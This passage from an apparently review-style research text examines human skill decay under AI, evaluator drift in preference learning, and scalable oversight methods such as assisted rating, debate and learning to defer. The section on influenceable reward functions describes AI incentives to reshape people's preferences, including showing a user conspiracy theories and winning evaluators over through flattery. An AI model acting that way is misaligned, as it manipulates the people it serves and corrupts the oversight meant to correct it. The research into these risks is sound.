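A more important exception arises when the evidence from the reviewer and the checker doesn't simply add up. Some tools are more useful to experts. For example, a warning that two processes could overwrite each other's data helps most when the reviewer can work out whether it is right. A better checker of this kind could make skill more valuable. But if people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, the formula overstates how much they detect together. Testing the same people with and without the checker could reveal either problem.

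### Skill as insurance

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that maintains its workers' skills for when its AI fails. The workers are less capable than the AI, so involving them lowers output while the AI is working. The firm still involves them if it may need them later.

Singh and colleagues distinguish the AI's capability (how good its work is) from its reliability (how often it works at all). If workers can't change employers, a firm that expects a more reliable AI involves them less. Expecting a more capable AI doesn't change how much the firm involves them, because the quality of the AI's work is irrelevant when it is out of action. Gan and Gan reach a different result because their reviewers also help while the checker is working, so a better checker makes skill less valuable to the reviewers even if the checker fails as often as before.

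A more reliable AI also gives workers less practice. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, workers keep their skill if 57% of the work goes through them when the AI fails 45% of the time, but they need 92% when it fails 5% of the time. These figures put Bainbridge's argument in numerical form. However, the calculation assumes that workers forget faster the further they fall below the AI's level. This is questionable because it implies that replacing the AI with a more capable one would speed up forgetting even if people practised as much as before, and research on skill decay gives no reason to expect that.

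If workers can change employers, firms have another reason to involve them, since people prefer jobs that build their skills. This mostly benefits the more skilled workers, whose extra skill is worth the most to other employers.

A firm's interests can also differ from its workers'. Caosun and Aral (2026) describe an "augmentation trap", in which AI use leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes than they would be without it. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the trap arises when the person deciding on AI use plans less far ahead than the worker, or when the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker. A firm can't detect the trap from output figures, because AI raises short-run productivity whether or not skill is falling. The accounting firm that gave up its software had a similar problem.

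### The "enrichment paradox"

The most dramatic claim comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They argue that human capability collapses abruptly once AI passes a threshold, and name the effect after a result in ecology in which a richer food supply for prey destabilises both predator and prey. For a population of identical people, their equations are

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD,$$

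$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\big[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D\big].$$

*H* is human capability, *D* the share of work people delegate and *K* the AI's capability. People learn by practising, at a rate α, and forget as they delegate, at a rate β. Learning is slow for people with little skill, but the small number ε keeps it from stopping. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ).

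In simulations of 100 people, average capability stays above 0.80 while *K* is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where the fall is steepest, and estimate from benchmark scores that GPT-4 had roughly reached it in March 2023. At a *K* of 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises capability from 0.16 to 0.31.

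Park and colleagues fit the forgetting rate, β, to four findings, including the 17% lower exam scores in Turkey and the fall in adenoma detection in Poland. Each fit uses one decline over one period, which some value of β will always reproduce. They acknowledge that the fits have "zero degrees of freedom" and so can't test the model. The fits also hold delegation constant, which removes the feedback that produces the threshold. Park and colleagues say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The evidence for the decay rates is also weak, because the Turkish pupils learned less than a comparison group, which is different from forgetting, and the model treats 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of skill.

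A larger test uses 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries, taken from the international PISA school tests between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The model fits closely with three parameters, while simple exponential decay needs 16, but the count of three excludes the starting score the model needs for each country. The fit also takes internet use as given, so again it doesn't test the feedback. Curriculum changes and the pandemic's disruption of schools may also have affected scores over those years.

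Two features of the equations make collapse look more likely and more permanent than it has to be. Peer pressure can raise delegation but never lower it. Also, with the baseline values, where γ and δ are equal, once delegation exceeds 1 − *K*, it can only grow. At the threshold of 0.85, even perfectly skilled people who delegate more than 15% of their work will delegate still more.

Park and colleagues also state that people who had lost all their skill would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to regain half of it. Solving their equation with their own values gives about 92 units, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 78. With their baseline forgetting rate, full delegation reduces skill from 1 to 0.05 in about 100 units. Recovery without AI would therefore take about as long as the loss, so the loss would be far from irreversible.

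### Observations that would count against the models

Ordinary forgetting would also leave people who delegate more with less skill, so finding that pattern would not show that any of these feedback loops exist. Huang and Vishnoi propose a stricter test, in which researchers would give people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, estimate the model's parameters and predict who will end up with low skill. The tasks are chosen at random because people left to themselves may keep the ones they are already good at. It would count against the model if its predictions had no relation to later unaided performance, if early reliance made no difference among people who started with equal skill, or if a better AI didn't move the dividing line. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have demonstrated the procedure only on invented data.

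Gan and Gan's account would be most damaged by evidence that reviewers' unaided detection does not decline after they stop practising. If inexpensive training maintained that skill, a better checker would not necessarily leave reviewers with less skill to fall back on. Park and colleagues' threshold requires people's capability to drop suddenly as AI improves, then recover little or not at all when they stop using it. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a weak test of this threshold because its experienced doctors may never have come to depend on the aid.

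The improvement among Go professionals doesn't contradict Huang and Vishnoi's result about better AI, because the players never delegate their matches. But it is evidence against the simplest version of the model, in which people learn nothing from the AI.

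## Preference learning when the evaluator changes

Most methods for training AI on human preferences treat judgments that many people made over months or years as noisy readings of one fixed set of preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" (annotators are evaluators who label data) among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. How harmful drift is depends on its cause, which researchers often can't determine from the labels alone.

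### One reward function and one reliability

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the chance that an evaluator prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The rewards *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> measure how good each answer is by the evaluator's preferences, and σ turns any number into a probability. β is the evaluator's reliability. The evaluator chooses at random when β = 0 and nearly always picks the answer with the higher reward when β is very high. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 1.73, the evaluator picks the better answer 85% of the time.

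The reward function *r* does not vary over time, so the model assumes that evaluators want the same things throughout labelling. β is also constant, which means that they are assumed to judge equally well throughout. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically use one β for all annotators and comparisons. Developers also usually treat the labels as independent, although evaluators who consult the same assistant may all make the same mistake.

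Some versions relax part of this by giving each annotator a separate β, as Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical review of RLHF. Such a model can account for some annotators being less careful than others, but not for an annotator becoming less careful over time.

β and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, so a lower β has exactly the same effect on a comparison as a smaller gap. Developers normally set β to 1. If evaluators become less reliable, the reward model therefore learns that good and bad answers are closer in quality than they are.

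### Random mistakes and copied mistakes

Suppose an evaluator's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% because of random error. With β set to 1, the learned gap is the logarithm of the odds of a correct choice:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73, \qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85.$$

The gap between the better and worse answers halves but still favours the better one, so training still pushes the AI towards it, only more weakly. Extra labels can make up for much of the loss. If nine evaluators judge independently, their majority verdict is right 99% of the time when each is 85% accurate, and 90% of the time when each is 70% accurate.

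Lost skill and inattention both add random error, but inattention can do more damage to the labels on obvious comparisons. If an evaluator's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% only because their judgment has become less sharp (a lower β), they still get a comparison right about 90% of the time if they used to get it right 99% of the time. If accuracy falls by the same amount because they guess on 43% of comparisons and judge the rest as well as before, they get that same comparison right only 78% of the time.

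Copying an AI's mistakes is more dangerous, because the errors all point the same way. Take only the comparisons on which an AI assistant recommends the worse answer. If an evaluator who would be 85% accurate alone copies the recommendation a fraction *c* of the time, the evaluator chooses the better answer with probability 0.85(1 − *c*). This drops below one half when

$$c > 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.85} \approx 0.41.$$

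Above 41% copying, the learned preference reverses, and training pushes the AI towards the worse answer. At 50% copying, the gap is about −0.30. More labels from evaluators who behave the same way only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Skill loss also lowers the threshold for reversal, to 29% for an evaluator who is 70% accurate alone.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the evaluator copies it half the time, the evaluator's accuracy across all comparisons rises from 85% to 87.5%. A developer who tracked only that figure would see an improvement, even though the labels had reversed on the tenth of comparisons where the assistant was wrong. This matters more if the assistant's mistakes share a pattern that a reward model could learn, such as a preference for long answers. Experiments on AI-assisted rating can measure how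 often evaluators copy the assistant.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out the more general case. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from people whose chance of preferring one kind of answer has shifted by δ, the average preference shifts by *f*δ, however many labels the developer collects. With 20% of labels shifted by 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, which gives a learned reward gap of 0.12. Training can amplify this small gap. In RLHF, developers penalise the AI for moving away from its starting point. If the penalty has strength λ, a reward gap of Δ*r* multiplies the odds of the favoured answer, in the ideal case, by *e*<sup>Δ*r*/λ</sup>, which is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

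They hypothesise that distressed annotators come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no direct evidence of this from preference labelling, and they chose the numbers for illustration. But the arithmetic applies to any shift that annotators share, including one that came from years of working with similar assistants.

Shared conditions also make a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within groups is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent people. The data that could explain a shift are mostly missing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often contain timestamps and sometimes annotator identities, but usually nothing about workload, breaks or what the annotator had seen before.

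### Several explanations for the same labels

In a hypothetical example, evaluators compare plain, correct answers with polished answers that contain an error. They choose the plain answer 80% of the time in January and 60% in December. The product of β and the reward gap has fallen from 1.39 to 0.41, and at least four explanations fit this drop.

| Explanation | What changed | Sensible response |
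|---|---|---|
| New values | Evaluators now care more about polish | Train on the newer labels |
| Lost skill | They notice the error less often | Trust the older labels more, and retrain the evaluators |
| Moved criterion | They notice it but want stronger evidence before counting it | Clarify the instructions |
| Harder outputs | The AI's errors have become subtler | Give evaluators more time or help |

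Comparisons offer some protection against a shift in the evaluator's criterion. If an evaluator becomes equally lenient towards both answers, the change cancels out, whereas it would directly alter an "accept" or "reject" label. The change doesn't cancel out when only one answer has a fault to be lenient about, as in this example.

Collecting more labels of the same kind may not show whether the evaluator's rewards or reliability changed. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences generated by it would be enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. When both the rewards and the reliability can change, preference comparisons alone no longer meet that standard.

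Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a stronger result about inferring what people want from what they do. They split behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", meaning everything that turns wants into actions, including mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a person who pursues certain goals fairly well behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals but tends to act against them, and the second description is about as simple as the first.

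The proof allows people to err in any way, which makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. Assuming that evaluators usually beat chance on easy questions rules out the backwards person. But that assumption comes from outside the labels, and a developer still needs other evidence to choose between the four explanations in the table. For example, showing evaluators the January comparisons again in December would rule out harder outputs as the cause of any change in their labels.

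Discarding inconsistent evaluators can change the conclusions drawn from preference data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100. They argue that many responses never expressed a real preference. That is probably true of some responses, but an evaluator who had learned something and changed their mind would also look inconsistent.

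### Standards that depend on what people have just seen

In one experiment, people rated the same action as good or bad depending on what came before it. For *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers programmed the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well in the first two runs. In the third, it always took the same acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

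| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Average rating of the first step in the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People rewarded the dog's step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. They did not clearly punish a good dog that got worse more harshly than a mediocre one that stayed the same, because the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. A fixed reward function can't represent these ratings, because people rated an identical action differently.

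MacGlashan and colleagues regard this as sensible teaching, since trainers can praise a clumsy first attempt, then withdraw the praise once the learner can do better. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats a rating as a judgement of whether an action was better or worse than the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. The experiment suggests that ratings of AI from different years may be on different scales. An answer that impressed evaluators of an early chatbot might earn a low score from the same people today, even if they have lost no skill and their values have not changed deeply.

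Comparing two outputs at the same moment avoids some of this, because the evaluator applies the same standard to both. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) applied this idea to ratings from 50 people who had watched AI agents learn three games, for five or ten minutes each. It converted the ratings into comparisons only between moments within the same five seconds, and treated small differences as ties. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on the raw ratings. The paper's plots show that similar behaviour received very different ratings, which Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations. However, the plots don't show when the ratings were given, so careless rating could produce the same pattern.

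People who write their own standards also revise them as they go. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic tests. They graded the output of an AI system that picked out names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, though this meant starting a new round. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two at first failed any output that contained a word other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the words be proper nouns.

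The paper calls this "criteria drift". People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. One participant gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Fixing the standard at the start would have made the data tidier but less accurate as a record of what that participant thought.

Adding a criterion after noticing a new fault is different from relaxing one because the AI keeps failing it. Developers who relaxed a criterion may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the errors. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt about its own participants, whose attention may have narrowed to whatever stood out in the outputs they saw. Both studies were short, so they don't show whether criteria keep changing for months. *Who Validates the Validators?*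 suggests that they probably do, because each change to the AI gives people different outputs to react to.

### Choice blindness

Asking evaluators to explain their choices may not reveal why their labels have changed. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that people often defend choices they never made. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant called an answer they had just rejected "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

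The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because ordinary labelling systems don't swap answers. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to catch the change. Some of their justifications matched the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered more than they reported. The result is better evidence that an evaluator's explanation can't confirm a past label. Wu also cites experiments in which swaps changed people's later choices, including how they intended to vote. If the same happens in labelling, which Wu did not test, a mistaken label could turn into a real preference.

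Wu then trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels. Halving the average reward gap took random reversal of 16% of labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one. In the first worked case above, the gap halves when about 21% of labels are reversed. The usual check, how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, showed little of this effect, falling by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed.

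Which labels were wrong mattered more. Reversing the 30% of comparisons with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A less skilled evaluator would probably make the most mistakes on close comparisons, so the errors from a modest loss of skill could do more harm than the same number of random errors. A bad reward model can also appear to work. When Wu used a model trained with half the labels reversed to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the scores it gave its picks rose with the number of answers, although the picks were no better than random ones.

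### Estimating each evaluator's accuracy over time

Companies that pay several people to label the same item can estimate each person's accuracy from how often they agree with the others. Older methods give each person one lifetime score, which assumes that their accuracy stays constant. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, tested that assumption on 6 million dated labels that 2,413 workers at the Chinese company NetEase produced over about six months. The workers answered three-choice questions, such as which of several gestures differed most from the others. On some batches, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall average by more than 50 percentage points.

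Estimating workers' accuracy separately for each batch, which they usually finished within a day, improved nine of the eleven methods tested. The best method went from 95.3% to 96.7% of items correct, about 30% fewer errors. Batches also differed in the type of question, but estimating accuracy by type alone raised that method only to 95.4%, so type explains little of the gain. Some batches may have been harder than others of the same type. Accuracy varied from batch to batch, but it is less clear whether it followed a lasting trend.

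*Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) uses the time a worker spends on a task to help judge how reliable the answer is. It also notes that workers typically improve with practice, and suggests modelling such changes as an extension.

These methods work because most of the group is usually right. If everyone's judgment shifts in the same direction, the majority shifts too, and the method will give its lowest scores to the few people who haven't changed. Many preference datasets also have only one label per comparison, so one evaluator's label can't be compared with another's.

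Horter and colleagues avoid the need for a group by having an AI estimate the probability that a cognitive bias influenced each choice. Labels that look biased get a lower β, so they count less. In tests with three biased labels for every sound one, models trained this way were more likely to choose the unbiased answer than models trained normally. However, the researchers built the data from questions that had a right answer and were designed to expose known biases. In oversight, this approach would let an AI decide how much each human judgment counts, which would make those judgments a weaker check on AI.

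### Treating the person as a learner

A person who is still learning can reveal preferences that an expert's behaviour would hide. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of two actions, each of which produces an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they like. Someone still learning the odds will tend to repeat an action that produced the fruit they wanted and abandon one that didn't. An observer who knows the person is learning can infer the preference from these choices.

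Giles and Chan also simulated people finding their way around a small grid, with an observer trying to infer which of 25 possible reward functions a person had. Guessing would give the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed that the person wasn't learning did barely better than that. An observer who knew that the person was learning, but was wrong about the details of how, usually did much better and often gave the true reward function a probability of 20% or more.

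This result is encouraging for modelling changing evaluators, because a roughly correct account of the change may be enough. But the simulated people only ever improved. Giles and Chan point out that it makes sense to let people practise before collecting data, because an observer who expects steady behaviour does worst on the earliest attempts. If an evaluator is losing skill, the earliest judgments would be the best ones, and a model that assumed improvement would give more weight to the later, worse ones.

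### Giving recent labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward function change with time. Their method, NS-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A label from time *t* receives the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1},$$

where *T* is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and monthly steps, last month's labels count in full, those from a year earlier count for 0.54 and those from two years earlier for 0.29.

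Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's expected regret, meaning how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one for present preferences. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4}.$$

Here *n* is the number of labels, *d* is the number of features that describe an answer, and *B*<sub>T</sub> is an upper limit on how far preferences have moved in total. If *B*<sub>T</sub> stays the same, halving the regret limit takes 16 times as many labels. In standard results for stable preferences, the limit shrinks with *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, so halving it takes only four times as many. The proof applies to a simplified class of models and requires labels from every period.

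In their experiments, Son and colleagues created the drift artificially, for example by moving gradually from survey answers typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Its advantage was largest after a sudden and recent change, when most of the data was out of date. When preferences hadn't changed, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

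The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) updates preferences even faster. It keeps a written memory of each user's preferences and revises it after a correction, such as a user saying that they now prefer Sprite to Coke. If a user's preferences change *K* times and each correction reveals the right answer, outdated preferences cause at most about *K* mistakes. The method treats every such correction as a true statement of what the user now wants, which is reasonable for drinks but less so when someone who has grown tired of an agent's safety checks tells it to stop asking.

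### Why the remedies conflict

Favouring recent labels is right when people's values have changed but wrong when their skill has declined. This is an inference from how the methods work. Son and colleagues simulated changes in what people wanted but did not test evaluators whose skill was declining.

Suppose a developer has 25 months of labels, with the same number from each month, and evaluators changed their minds ten months ago. If all labels count equally, the new preference has 40% of the weight, and the trained model follows the old one. If each label's weight is instead multiplied by 0.95 for every month of its age, the new preference has 56%, and the model follows it, as it should.

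Suppose instead that evaluators' values stay the same, but they gradually begin to copy an AI assistant. On comparisons where the assistant is wrong, copying rises steadily from 0 to 70% over the same 25 months, and people who judge for themselves are 85% accurate. With equal weights, 55% of the total weight favours the better answer. With a monthly weight of 0.95, only 49% does, so the weighting that recovered the new preference in the previous case now favours the worse answer.

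A decline in accuracy does much less harm when the errors are random. If accuracy falls steadily from 85% to 70%, favouring recent labels lowers the average accuracy from 77.5% to about 76%. The choice of weights therefore matters most when evaluators' errors are biased in one direction. Son and colleagues' formula for choosing γ discounts old labels faster when preferences seem to have changed more, so a developer who mistook growing deference for a change in values would discount the older, better labels faster as deference grew.

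Developers could weigh older and recent labels differently depending on the question. Whether a program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's values, so a change in those labels suggests that evaluators' accuracy has changed or that outputs have become harder to judge. Tone is mostly a matter of taste, so there is more reason to favor recent labels. Many judgments involve both accuracy and taste. An evaluator who now accepts long, repetitive code may have changed their taste or forgotten why such code is hard to maintain.

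### When the AI can change the person

Son and colleagues treat preference change as something that happens to people from outside. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that can cause the change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step for rewards, by giving the person a cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world, and each θ has its own reward function for judging what the AI does.

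In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them and would rate the first exposure at −100. That exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will show him the theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because by then the later ratings outweigh the first. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change a person permanently if doing so leads to higher average ratings in the long run.

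Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably remove the incentive. A system that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
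| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the AI changed them |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
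| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Limits the AI and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every possible version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

These results describe incentives in simplified examples and don't show how any particular AI behaves. A model that learns from a finished set of labels can't influence the people who already supplied them, though it may influence the evaluators who label data for its successors. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is closest to final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it. That rewards a model for winning them over by flattery or leaving things out.

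The table also applies to choosing which labels to trust. Training only on the oldest labels, like initial reward, risks locking in views that people have since abandoned for good reasons. Favouring the newest labels gives priority to evaluators whom AI may already have changed. Following the last row, a cautious developer could train only on comparisons where earlier and later evaluators agree, and send the rest to people who can investigate why they differ. No one appears to have tested this, and it would share that row's weakness, because the more evaluators changed, the fewer comparisons there would be to train on.

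## Assisted rating and debate when the evaluator changes

When people can't judge an output reliably, collecting more or newer labels doesn't help much, so developers turn to scalable oversight. They can give people AI help, have two AIs argue in front of them, or send them only the cases on which the AI is unsure. All three approaches depend on some human ability, which can improve or decline. That ability improved in the one large experiment that went back to the same pool of raters.

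### What each method needs from people

In assisted rating, a person judges an output using an AI's evidence, criticism or verdict. This works only if the person can tell when that help is wrong. In debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. For debate to work, true arguments must persuade the judge more often than false ones. Hybridisation, which divides cases between people and an AI, works only if people are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive.

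Machine-learning researchers study one form of hybridisation under the name "learning to defer". In the standard version, the system hands a case *x* to a person when

$$P(\text{person correct} \mid x) \;\ge\; P(\text{AI correct} \mid x).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work in the field assumes the person's reliability is fixed. A system fitted in January will still use, in December, its January estimate of the person's reliability.

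| Method | Ability it relies on | If that ability falls | If that ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted rating | Telling good help from bad | Labels repeat the AI's mistakes | Help that used to be useful can drag people down |
| Debate | Recognising a sound refutation | False arguments can win regularly | Judges could settle harder questions than they are given |
| Hybridisation | Beating the AI on the cases sent to people | The system sends cases to the weaker judge | The system keeps cases that people would judge better |

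### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested hybridisation and assisted rating together. The task was to decide whether a single sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from real conversations and took the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth. Their AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how many of the usable runs agreed.

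In the first wave, 475 online workers rated the sentences without AI. The hybrid used the AI's verdict for sentences where the AI's confidence was above 0.62, and the workers' majority vote for the other 280.

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Unaided people, individually | 75.1% | not given for this wave |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
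| Hybrid with unaided people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid with people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were much less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were difficult for the AI. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they report the result, so the result probably overstates the hybrid's performance slightly.

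A second wave compared nine kinds of AI help with no help. On the 280 sentences, only one kind reliably raised individual accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. This kind showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

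Jain and colleagues also tried a simple debate, in which people saw one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". People's accuracy was 64.9%, not reliably different from accuracy without help. The display had twice as much text as any other, and people may have ignored it.

The 91.3% figure comes from a further run in which 264 people saw the evidence. Anyone from the earlier waves could take part, so some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice rather than the evidence.

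### When the raters improved

A later wave drew on the same pool of workers. Unaided, individual workers got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they got 74.1% right, up from 67.3% in the second wave. The evidence that had helped before no longer made a detectable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

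The AI had not changed, but human judgment, the standard in this case, had improved. The AI's verdicts on those sentences were still right 60.5% of the time, so an average rater's lead over it had doubled from about 7 points to about 14, and each mistaken deference did more harm. A developer who had tested the assistant once and kept using it would have been making good raters worse.

The reason the raters improved is less clear. Jain and colleagues attribute it to practice on this task and on similar ones that other teams ran with the same pool. That is plausible, but they don't report how the same individuals scored in both waves. Less accurate workers may have dropped out, and some workers may have seen the same sentences before. Raters may also have spent longer on each sentence, since the pace fell from 25 ratings an hour in the first wave to 13 in the last. However, the figure of 13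 averages four groups, and three of them had AI help, which slowed people down.

The paper reports the first wave's majority-vote accuracy as 80.6% in its main text but 84.7% in its appendix. The last wave's was 85.8%. If the appendix is right, majority accuracy barely improved, and individuals would mostly have become more consistent, making fewer of the random errors that a vote already cancels out. The last wave also had fewer votes per sentence, which would have lowered its majority accuracy.

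Pay seems an unlikely explanation. In a side experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unaided accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and people still followed the AI's wrong verdicts. Shaw and Nave's bonus worked much better on their puzzles, but it came with immediate feedback on every answer.

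### How far people could fall

All of the hybrid's advantage comes from the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI gets about 169 of them right, while a majority vote of unaided people gets about 200. Those 30 extra correct answers, out of 1,918, raise accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% for the hybrid. If people's accuracy on these sentences fell from 71.3% to 60.5%, the hybrid would do no better than the AI. If it fell to 50%, the hybrid would score about 86.2%, and the developer would get better labels by leaving people out.

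A fall of that size is plausible. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy breast scans they correctly cleared was 11 points lower in the late morning than in the early morning. The task is different and the figure covers only healthy scans, but it suggests that tiredness or a shift in the decision criterion could erase the whole margin without any lasting loss of skill.

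The margin also depends on how people rate the sentences. In the second wave, a single unaided rater was only 7 points better than the AI on these sentences, while a majority vote with evidence was 24 points better. A better AI would narrow the margin even if people's accuracy stayed the same. It would also have low confidence on different sentences, so the developer would need to measure people's accuracy again on the new set.

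The AI made about 236 mistakes on the full set, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. Nobody reviewed those sentences in this design, so more than half of the AI's errors would remain however skilled the raters became.

### Systems that adjust to a changing expert

Mou and colleagues let the person's chance of being right vary over time, and train the system to estimate it partly from the person's recent results. They tested this on image labelling with simulated experts, whose accuracy changed over time in the same way as that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped most sharply, the combined accuracy of person and AI rose from 90.4% to 93.7%. For the other two, it rose by 2.2 and 0.9 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, though the smallest could have been due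 to chance.

These changes happened within a single session of 200 images, and the system had learned in training when each annotator usually got worse. It therefore hardly needed feedback, and withholding all of it lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A slow loss of skill over two years would give the system no such pattern to learn from, so it would depend on feedback, and someone would have to check whether the person's past decisions were right.

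*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system with experts whose accuracy varies more widely, from perfect to random guessing, and who are sometimes unavailable. This drift is also simulated.

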